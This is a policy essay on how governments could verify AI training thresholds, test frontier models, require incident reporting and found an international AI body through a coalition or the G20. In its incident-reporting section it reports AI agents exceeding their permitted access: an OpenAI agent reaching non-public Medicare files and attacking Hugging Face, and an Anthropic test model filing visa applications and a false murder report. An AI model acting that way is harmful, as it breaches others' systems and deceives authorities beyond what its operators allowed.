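A checker who has found a data centre must still work out what its chips are doing. Checkers cannot tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by electricity use alone, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and no published study measures how often relying on electricity use would raise a false alarm.

A better method is to repeat some of the training. Developers save copies of a model as it learns. A checker could pick a saved copy at random, continue the training with the declared data, and see whether the result roughly matches the next copy. If the company had saved 1,000 copies at regular intervals, repeating 10 of the intervals would take only about 1% of the original computing. If a repeat always exposed a false interval, 10 random repeats would have an 89% chance of catching a company that had falsified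 20% of the intervals, but only an 18% chance if it had falsified 2%. Baker and colleagues add that a company might be able to fake an account that passes, so the checker would need further tests.

To repeat the training, a checker would need the model's weights, the data and the code, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small group of computers that both sides guard. The company could load its secrets onto them, and only a short answer, such as whether the results matched, would leave the building.

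Some chips can offer similar protection for safety tests. The company loads an encrypted model and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The chip runs only a program that both have approved, and then releases the score. The company does not see the questions, so it cannot prepare for them, and the evaluator does not get a copy of the model. AISI, the British testing institute, has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

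Even a perfectly secure test can make a model seem safer than it is. Getting a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus shows that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't rule this out, because the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way.

Records and staff can expose lies that machines would miss. An AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather forecasts would invite questions, and it would also have to keep its employees quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, the model it released in 2023, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance of at least one report. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why secrets are harder to keep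 in large teams. As AI takes over more of the engineering, companies will need fewer people to train a model, so violations will be less likely to be reported.

### What a checker could use today

The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues list programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. None of these needs new technology. Checkers can already use satellite images, purchase records and tests that companies agree to as well. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could combine several of these methods, because they would see documents, talk to staff and test models.

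The other three methods would monitor the chips directly, and engineers have not finished any of them.

- Security features inside the chips could keep a reliable log of what each one did. This could give the most exact answer, but the checker would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and owners might have to replace older chips.
- Devices on the cables could record the data that chips send one another. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the most thorough version would require new hardware around the chips.
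- Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs, to see whether the chips did more work than the company declared. They would give only an approximate answer.

Precise monitoring might require a cable device or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Research is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to record a cluster's network traffic for later checking in a way that rival governments could both trust. The design is schematic and does not address how to find undeclared chips.

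A body founded in 2027 could therefore collect declarations, compare them with records, interview staff and test models with the companies' consent. It would have a fair chance of exposing a large lie that many people knew about. It could not show the US government that a Chinese data centre had done only what the Chinese government declared, or give the Chinese government the same assurance about an American one. These checks might be enough for a duty to publish test results, since a government loses little if a rival cheats, but they would not be enough for a strict limit on training, where one hidden run could give the cheat a lead.

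### Turning a threshold into chips and weeks

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, suggested extra safety measures for models trained with around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in a July 2026 report, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*. Other proposals would set much lower thresholds. Suppose governments use the group's lower figure and require companies to declare any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more.

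An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If it achieves 40% of that maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to reach the threshold. The run would take 289 days with 10,000 chips and about 29 days with 100,000.

A company that wanted to finish in three months would need about 32,000 H100s. They would use about 32 megawatts of electricity, well above the level at which satellites can usually identify a data centre. So at first, a checker would have a good chance of finding the site of an undeclared run.

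Better algorithms would soon change this. The table starts with a model that needs exactly 10²⁶ operations when the rule begins, and assumes that the computing needed falls to a third each year, the rate cited by Scher and colleagues.

| Years after the rule begins | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in three months | Must the company declare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | Yes |
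| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | No |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | No |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | No |

Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep covering models of the same ability. But within two years, a checker would have to find sites with 3,600 chips, which are much harder to identify from above. More companies could also afford a training run of that size. Faster chips would make checking even harder, because a company would need fewer of them.

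If governments left the threshold alone, the rule would cover only the runs that used the most computing. Baker and colleagues accept something like this, because they think limiting computing power probably can't keep an ability out of reach forever. They say checkers should watch the most advanced models, so that governments learn about new abilities and prepare defences before models with the same abilities become cheap to train. If a declared model was very good at breaking into hospital computers, for example, hospitals would have some time to fix their systems before many other people could train one like it.

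Dividing the work would also weaken the rule. Suppose a company trains a model in four stages of 3 × 10²⁵ operations each. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but no stage reaches the threshold. The rule would need to count all the computing behind a model, including earlier versions and work by partner companies. A company could also divide a single stage among several data centres, none of which would look unusual, so Baker and colleagues count all the chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, wherever they are. Satellites are little help in counting chips across many buildings, so the checker would rely more on purchase records and staff.

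The same percentage error in measurement leaves more computing unaccounted for at a bigger company. If sensors could measure a company's total computing only to within 10%, the uncertainty at a company with a million H100s would equal the work of 100,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about four weeks. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at plants that process a lot of plutonium. An honest company's figures will sometimes not add up, so Baker and colleagues would have the checker ask for an explanation before demanding an investigation or a temporary halt.

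The rule would also not cover what happens to a model after training. Someone who stole a copy could do harm with it while staying far below the threshold.

### Who gets to test the models

The British and American testing institutes need companies' consent to test their models, whereas the European Commission can insist on it. The British institute, AISI, has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US government hired a director for CAISSI in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

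Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House of Representatives committee approved a bill in June that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding. If Congress passed the bill, it could protect the centre from sudden changes.

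If the United States told an international body that a model was safe, other members would want to know who had tested it and how. They would find it hard to judge a result from a tester that published nothing.

The UK's AISI has money and expertise, but the most important models come from another country. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* said a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request was not a legal order. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, and that a senior official defended it as the policy for every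 new frontier model.

By then AISI had missed the chance to test one important model. Anthropic had given it the original Mythos to test in April, but not a later version, Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The White House's request may have been the reason. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

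On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed the reversal to Reuters.

American officials understandably worried that a model able to find flaws in US government computers would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and they wanted to fix those flaws before foreigners saw the model. But if they hesitated to show a model to testers from the United Kingdom, one of the closest American allies, they would be much more reluctant to show one to an international body with Chinese members. The Chinese government would probably be just as reluctant to let American evaluators see Chinese models.

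An international evaluator would therefore need consent from both the developer and its government. It would be safer to have that consent in writing, with a deadline. If US testers used all 30 days allowed under the voluntary American arrangement and the company released the model the next day, the evaluator would see it no earlier than the public. An agreement could reserve the last 10 of those days for the evaluator, or require the company to delay the release a little.

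If governments would not allow that, the evaluator could supply a common set of tests for each country to run on its own companies' models. International staff could watch the tests without handling the models. They would learn less than by running the tests themselves and would have to trust the home government more, but the United States and China might agree to this arrangement.

### The Medicare breach and a 72-hour rule

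Incident reporting is the easiest duty for governments to accept, because a company has to describe only what went wrong, not how it trained its model. The Strategic Foresight Group recommends that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours. A breach in Australia shows how much such a deadline would help.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. Australian officials disclosed the breach publicly on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

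If the 72 hours began when OpenAI discovered the breach, it would have had to notify Australia between 4 August and 3 September, depending on when in August it found out. The government would have heard between one and about five weeks sooner. It could have used that time to close the gap, look for other damage and warn other agencies. But the rule would not have shortened the six weeks or more before OpenAI noticed the breach.

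If the 72 hours had begun at the breach, the deadline would have been 21 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. An early warning might have led OpenAI to tighten its controls in time. But a company cannot report a breach it does not know about, so such a deadline would work only if companies also had a duty to monitor their agents closely and check the logs promptly.

Anthropic also took a long time to detect some of its own incidents. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says that one of Anthropic's test models submitted a visa application through the US State Department's website in May 2026 and 19 more in August. Anthropic did not discover the applications until late September, when it found a series of incidents that also included a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski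 wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A 72-hour deadline that started on discovery would have begun about four months after the May application.

Both governments are now working on reporting rules. Australia wants AI companies to report incidents to the affected organisation and to the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber security agency, and hopes to introduce a bill by the end of the year, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). OpenAI has apologised for the breach and for reporting it late.

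In the United States, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty but named no penalties. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that eight days later the group's head, Jay Clayton, called a reporting process a central priority, and that the group was still considering mandatory requirements. The legal basis for the duty was therefore uncertain. Even so, an administration that opposes global AI regulation had accepted that companies should not decide for themselves whether to report an incident.

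An international body could turn these national duties into a common one. Its members would have to agree on what counts as serious, since a harmless visit to a public web page should not be treated like access to medical data. The first notice could give only the time, the systems affected and whether the agent was still active, and a fuller account could follow after an investigation. The body would have to keep the details confidential until the victim had repaired its computers, because a published report could show criminals how to repeat the attack.

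Some companies would be tempted not to report incidents, or not to look hard for them. A rule that punished late reports more severely than prompt ones would give them a reason to look for incidents and report them. A missing report is also easier to detect than a hidden training run, because the victim may have its own record of the intrusion. If victims reported to the same body, it could compare their reports with those from companies and ask about any incident that only one side had reported.

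Reports from victims would help when no developer knows what happened. In November 2026, a cyber attack disrupted services at the United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions. Associated Press (2026) reported that Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but that the authorities had not identified them. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have nothing to report.

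## Whether to begin without the United States and China

Most governments asking for common AI rules have no legal power over the companies the rules are mainly for. They could wait for the United States and China, or set up a body without them and try to make it worth joining.

The argument for waiting is that a body without the United States and China would not regulate the companies that matter. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models and the rest of the world released 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. Suppose the other countries agreed to block any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The rule might stop a French model, but a terrorist could use a more capable American or Chinese one. French companies would pay for the tests, and people in France would be hardly any safer.

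On the other hand, waiting for the United States and China would let those two governments decide whether anyone has rules at all. A smaller group could write standards, share the work of testing and buy only AI that meets the standards. If an accident later persuaded either government that rules were needed, that government could adopt ones that other countries had already tried.

### The governments that want to start

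Mark Carney, the Prime Minister of Canada, made the general argument at Davos in January 2026. He said the great powers no longer accepted limits, but middle powers, meaning influential states other than the United States and China, could still build a new order together. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, took up the argument at Chatham House in October and called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern democratic technology, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

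Canada wants a "technology stability board" based on the Financial Stability Board. It would evaluate models before release to see whether they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That goes further than the Financial Stability Board, which reviews countries rather than individual banks. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has offered to work with Canada and others on evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers.

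Canada's commitment is hard to judge. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to its domestic legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On 3 December he said governments needed to "set something up very quickly", but he would not say whether they had agreed to create the board (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*).

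Some people close to the British government have similar views. One told Politico that the country needed something like a coalition of the willing, and another said that success would be a huge victory for middle powers, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The phrase "coalition of the willing" recalls the group of countries supporting Ukraine, which has worked on a post-war security plan for nearly two years and does not yet have one. Andy Burnham still wants American and Chinese agreement through the G20, so for him a coalition would be a way to secure that agreement.

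Chatham House's analysts also favour cooperation, and want the United Kingdom to coordinate middle powers while leading on AI security. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a country could specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, which would give it something the larger powers need.

But middle powers are a varied group, and Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* doubts that they have common interests. It also warns that Washington and Beijing can undermine anything they build. The article is more hopeful about setting standards than about security, because the two powers are less dominant in standard-setting.

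### What they could bargain with

Middle powers own several things that frontier companies need. The table draws partly on Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which argues for a coalition led by Europe, Japan and South Korea.

| Asset | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP | Trade rules restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers |
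| Chip-making equipment | The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips | American export rules reach some foreign equipment made with American technology |
| Data-centre sites | Abu Dhabi plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus | Its chips need American export licences |
| Talent | South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China | American companies can hire researchers away |
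| Evaluation expertise | AISI has about $80 million a year | Companies can refuse to let it test their models |

Public purchasing may be the easiest of these to use. If EU authorities spent 1% of their purchasing budget on AI, that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money behind the EU's latest plan for large AI data centres. Brookings wants governments to reserve part of their purchasing for one another's industrial AI, to build up their own companies. Governments could put safety conditions in the same contracts. For example, a public hospital might buy diagnostic software only if the underlying model had passed the group's tests.

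ASML's chipmaking machines provide less leverage than they appear to. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2019, so it cannot threaten to withhold them. Cutting off American chipmakers would soon hurt every country that buys chips, including the Netherlands. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold such supplies because that would invite a confrontation.

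Host countries could attach safety conditions to land and electricity for data centres. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, and they keep some of it abroad. But a company could build its next site in a country with looser conditions, so the hosts would have to act together.

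Shared testing would cause the least friction. After AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then the minister responsible for the institute, said many countries wanted to learn from it. The British and Canadian governments have since agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, The St Kitts Nevis Observer reported. If one institute specialised in hacking and another in biology, a developer could put a model through one set of tests instead of ten.

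### How the ozone treaty spread

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with 24 countries and the European Community and eventually included every country in the UN. It mainly restricted CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later to stop using them altogether.

The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use, had ratified it, so the first members would not have to make sacrifices while most of the market carried on as before. Enough countries ratified it in time for it to take effect in January 1989.

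Members then made it costly to stay out. They banned CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. They also banned imports of non-members' goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it followed the rules. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Each new member left the remaining non-members with fewer places to buy and sell these products.

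Poorer countries that used few CFCs per person also got ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India still refused to join. They had contributed little to the damage and did not want to pay rich countries' companies for substitutes. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

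### What AI lacks

The ozone treaty included the United States, the world's leading producer of CFCs, from the start. DuPont, the country's largest CFC manufacturer, came to support international limits, partly because American companies expected their own government to regulate them anyway and a treaty would make foreign competitors follow similar rules. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes for CFCs. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none.

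American AI companies have less reason to support a foreign club. Their government opposes new regulators, so the club's rules would add to their burden rather than impose American burdens on their competitors. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman do support common standards, and strict state laws in California or Illinois could persuade other companies to do the same. But the companies might then ask Congress for one American standard instead of joining an international one.

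AI also has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator could keep food cold without CFCs, but a company that replaces a frontier model with a weaker one gets worse software.

The import ban would also be harder to copy. In 1993 the treaty's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals, and decided this was not feasible. The AI trade ban that Trager and colleagues propose has the same difficulty with goods made using AI but not containing it. A club could more easily restrict AI services and products that contain a model.

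The club's size would matter as much as it did for ozone. Suppose an American developer has annual sales of $40 billion and keeps 30 cents of profit from each dollar. Following the club's rules would cost it $2 billion a year, mostly by delaying releases. If club members accounted for 10% of its sales, leaving those markets would cost it only $1.2 billion a year in profit, so it would leave. If they accounted for 20%, leaving would cost $2.4 billion, so it would comply. The break-even share is about 17%, and it would be higher if Washington punished companies for cooperating.

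### What companies did to stay in Europe

Europe already has some evidence of what foreign AI companies will do to keep a market. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then brought it back four weeks later with age checks and a form that let Europeans object to their data being used for training.

The EU's AI Act is a broader test. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help developers comply with the law. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer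 was on the first list of signatories.

These signatures are modest evidence of market leverage. Several of the companies had already promised similar safety policies in Seoul, so signing may have required little change. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so it is too early to tell how companies respond to fines.

Companies can also withhold models from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models out of Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. European businesses went without those models, and the models became no safer for anyone else. A test before release has wider benefits if the company sells the same model everywhere, because fixing a fault for Europeans usually fixes it for Americans too.

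Brookings agrees that access to the European market has changed how American technology companies behave. But it warns that if Europe regulates AI without building its own, it will only be managing its dependence on foreign AI. Europe can probably use access to its market to get safety reports, tests and product changes from these companies, but it would need much more leverage to make one give up a training run.

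### If Washington retaliates

The United States could put pressure on a club's members. Brookings expects that it might restrict advanced chips, add conditions to cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security alliances to discourage them. When Washington ordered Anthropic in June to block foreigners' access to two models, the company could not check users' nationality quickly enough and suspended the models for everyone. A similar order could suddenly cut off the AI that a hospital in a member country uses.

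Washington may also press its partners to stay out of a body that begins without it. According to Brookings, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter in August that would bar participants in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, from "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. The immediate target was apparently China's organisation in Shanghai, but officials could apply the same words to a group of middle powers. Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

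Members could prepare by stockpiling chips, using several suppliers and making sure their software could move between cloud companies. They could also promise to help any member that Washington punished. These precautions would cost money and would not replace the best American models. A club that began with shared tests and incident reports, open to American companies, would give Washington less reason to retaliate than one that began with an import ban.

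### Rival sets of rules

A club without the United States and China could leave the world with three approaches to AI, one led by the middle powers, one by China and one by the United States. A Brazilian company might then have to pass different tests in Europe and in countries that followed Chinese standards. Worse, the groups might not warn each other about dangerous failures.

Different rules can still be compatible. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, studied 327 documents on AI from the G20 and three regional groups, and found that the documents often had similar aims but different means of achieving them. However, the shared priorities were subjects such as skills, climate and gender equality, and governments that agree on those can still disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

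A club could reduce the problem by accepting foreign test results. If a Chinese regulator used the same questions as the club's testers and tried as hard to get round a model's refusals, members would not need to repeat the tests. They would still need a way to check that the regulator had reported the results honestly.

Countries with ties to both sides could help. The presidents of Kazakhstan and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, and both countries have reportedly joined China's organisation. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica. Such governments would have good reason to resist a demand to choose one set of rules.

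### Whether India would join later

India might reject a finished set of rules because it did not help write them. Brookings would begin with Europe, Japan and South Korea, and lists India among the countries that could join over time. India might see this as another agreement that divides countries into founders and latecomers. The European Council on Foreign Relations would include India among the partners from the beginning.

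India would probably want computing power in return for joining, and the other middle powers have little to spare. Even Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans to rely on about 27,500 American chips. The club could more easily offer training for regulators, access to public contracts and help with testing. Including India from the start would slow the drafting, but leaving it out could mean reopening the agreement later, as the ozone treaty's members had to do after three years to bring India in.

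## How a G20 presidency could launch the body

The United States, China and India all belong to the G20, so the country that chairs it can put a plan for a new body to all three at once. The United Kingdom takes over the chair from the United States at the Miami summit in mid-December 2026 and holds it for about a year. No charter sets out the chair's powers, which come from custom and give it much more influence over what governments discuss than over what they do.

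### What the host can and cannot do

The G20 host picks the year's priorities, fixes the dates and chairs the meetings. It also writes the first draft of each text, so other governments have to argue for changes to its wording. The host can invite non-members too, so Burnham could ask Norway and Singapore, which want international oversight of AI, as well as testing institutes and AI companies.

A G20 presidency can set up a new group fairly easily. In 2025 South Africa created a G20 task force on AI and data. In *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, its deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, said the group would keep track of AI across all the other G20 working groups, from tourism to health. It planned an advice service on AI policy, mainly for poorer members, and a conference on African AI projects. He described its job as coordinating and advising,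 without centralising control. A British task force on frontier AI could start just as easily and draft the plan for a permanent body, but the next G20 host could let the task force lapse.

The host can also call leaders together before the annual summit. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia convened them by video 15 days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

The G20 takes no votes, so 20 members cannot overrule one that objects. If a government objects to a sentence, the host can soften it, drop it, or publish a summary in its own name that records the disagreement. India published such a summary after a finance ministers' meeting in February 2023, when Russia and China rejected wording on the war in Ukraine. Britain could report in a summary that 20 members wanted an AI body, but that would not make the remaining member join.

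A host also cannot control what its successor does. Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. When the G7 leaders met in Canada two years later, the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from their discussions, according to Shamir and Khullar (2025) in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. The leaders' statement on AI focused on growth and on adoption by governments and small businesses. Canada's government now wants a technology stability board, so a host can lose interest in a subject and regain it within 18 months.

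South Korea is due to take over the G20 presidency from the United Kingdom in 2028. It hosted the Seoul AI summit and has its own AI law, so it would probably be sympathetic to the body. Even so, the body would be more likely to last if it had its own staff and mandate and did not need each new host to revive it.

### A year of meetings

Leaders do little of the drafting. Each appoints a sherpa, a personal representative who negotiates the summit texts during the year. Finance ministers and central bank governors hold their own series of meetings, and other ministers meet once or twice on subjects such as health or digital technology.

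According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that sherpas usually settle the framework of what leaders will try to agree at their first meetings, in December or January, and the next in March. Supporters of a body therefore have about three months after the Miami summit to get it into that framework. The table combines Black's account with the usual order of a G20 year. The Manchester dates come from IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

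| When | Meeting | What supporters of a body would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Leaders in Miami | Private talks with the United States, China and India |
| December or January | First sherpa meeting | A group to draft the mandate |
| March 2027 | Next sherpa meeting | Agreement that leaders will decide on a body in Manchester |
| Spring and summer | Working groups and finance ministers | A home for the secretariat and an offer of money |
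| Summer or early autumn | Ministers responsible for AI | Approval of the draft mandate and the first task |
| October and November | Last sherpa meetings | Wording that no member will block |
| 27–28 November 2027 | Leaders in Manchester | The decision to create the body |

The mandate would cause the most argument. Suppose Britain first drafts a mandate for the body to "develop common tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons". The American sherpa might add that members will use the tests voluntarily. China's might add a line about respecting sovereignty, and India's might ask for help so that poorer countries can run the tests too. The body could still be useful with all three changes. It would be much more damaging to require a government's consent before the body could publish criticism of that government's testing, because the countries with frontier companies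 could then suppress the most important findings.

An existing organisation could house the secretariat, the small permanent office that organises meetings and looks after the texts. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, houses the Financial Stability Board's secretariat in Basel. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, houses the Financial Action Task Force's secretariat in Paris. China and India work with the Paris office although neither belongs to the OECD, so countries need not belong to the host organisation to join the new body.

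Money is a smaller problem. If 30 staff cost $250,000 each, including offices and travel, the secretariat would need $7.5 million a year, or about $357,000 from each of the G20's 21 members if they split it equally. The total is less than a tenth of AISI's budget, so the United Kingdom could pay for the first two years alone if others hesitated. Testing models would cost far more, but national institutes could do that work.

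The body also needs a first task it can finish. A common form for reporting serious incidents would suit it, since some governments are already writing national rules on incident reporting. A limit on training would be the wrong first task because the members would not agree on one before the first year's funding ran out.

### How earlier summits founded bodies

In July 1989 the G7 leaders, meeting in Paris and worried about the profits of the drug trade, created the Financial Action Task Force in a short passage of their declaration. A UN convention signed seven months earlier had required governments to make laundering drug money a crime. The leaders told the task force to study how to keep criminals' money out of the banks and to report by April 1990, and they asked France to call the first meeting.

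Sixteen members took part in the task force: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. They wrote 40 recommendations on time. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010. The task force was officially temporary for 30 years, because ministers renewed its mandate for fixed periods until 2019. At the start, its founders had not decided on the grey list, the evaluations or most of its present membership.

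The Financial Stability Board grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 set up in 1999 after a financial crisis in Asia. By 2008 the Forum had a secretariat and regular meetings, but it excluded China and India. In November 2008, two months after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the G20 leaders met in Washington and called for the Forum to admit the main emerging economies, which it did in March 2009. At a London summit chaired by Gordon Brown on 2 April, only four and a half months after the Washington meeting, the leaders gave it its new name and a stronger mandate. They approved the Board's charter in September, after it had started work.

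Governments have already created one such body for AI, though a much weaker one. In December 2018, during Canada's G7 presidency, the Canadian and French governments announced a plan for an international panel on AI, modelled partly on the UN's climate panel. France took up the plan when it chaired the G7 in 2019. The Trump administration at first refused to join, concerned that the panel would burden American companies and duplicate the OECD's work, but changed its mind in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI.

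The Global Partnership on AI began the next month with 15 members, including the United States and India but not China. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported its research. The partnership published studies and advice but never set rules for companies, and in 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work.

| | Financial Action Task Force | Financial Stability Board | Global Partnership on AI |
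|---|---|---|---|
| From announcement to results | Nine months to its first report | Under five months to its founding | 18 months to its launch |
| Main pressure | Drug money | A global financial crisis | Concern about AI, but no single crisis |
| What it built on | A new UN convention | An existing forum | The OECD's AI principles |
| United States at the launch | In favour | In favour | In favour, after months of refusal |
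| China and India at the launch | Neither | Both | India only |

The United States supported all three by the time they started. A crisis seems to make governments move faster, but the partnership started without one, and only the Board was created from an existing body. The table includes only bodies that came into existence. Proposals that failed might also have had a crisis or a suitable forum, so the table cannot show that either is enough to launch one.

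Kratsios's change of mind in 2020 is encouraging for Burnham, since Kratsios is again the White House technology adviser and again opposes global governance of AI. But he joined then to unite democracies against China, and that reason would not work for a body that includes China. Burnham would need a different argument for Washington, such as that the US would get early warning when a Chinese model causes an accident.

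### A network that could be converted

The international network of testing institutes is the closest thing in AI to the old Financial Stability Forum. At a meeting in December 2025, the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator at the same meeting. The United States is already a member.

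Burnham could propose in Manchester that the network admit China, India and the other G20 countries outside it, accept a mandate from the G20 leaders and hire a small permanent staff. This would be faster than creating a new body. The network's new name might also make the plan more acceptable to American officials who dislike talk of AI safety.

Admitting China would be harder than it was in 2009. The Financial Stability Forum mainly discussed rules and economic dangers, whereas the institutes test unreleased models that can break into computers. The White House had doubts about showing such models even to AISI. One solution is for all members to write test methods and share incident reports, while the institutes that companies trust continue to handle the models. China could then help decide how models are tested without receiving any from companies such as OpenAI.

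India, by contrast, would bring few secrets to worry about but also little testing experience, so it would need help to take a full part. The British government has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and could start with India.

### The G20's record on AI

AI has been on the G20's agenda for a decade. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Aleksei Turobov, 2025) describes a study of 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. The study found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. Members kept to the language of cooperation through the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

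Each host added a subject that interested it. Germany took up AI in finance, and Argentina took up education. In 2019 Japan got members to adopt non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Italy linked AI to workers' rights, Indonesia promoted tourism chatbots that could also help in a disaster, and Brazil dealt with biased hiring software. Under India's presidency in 2023, members promised to work together on international governance for AI.

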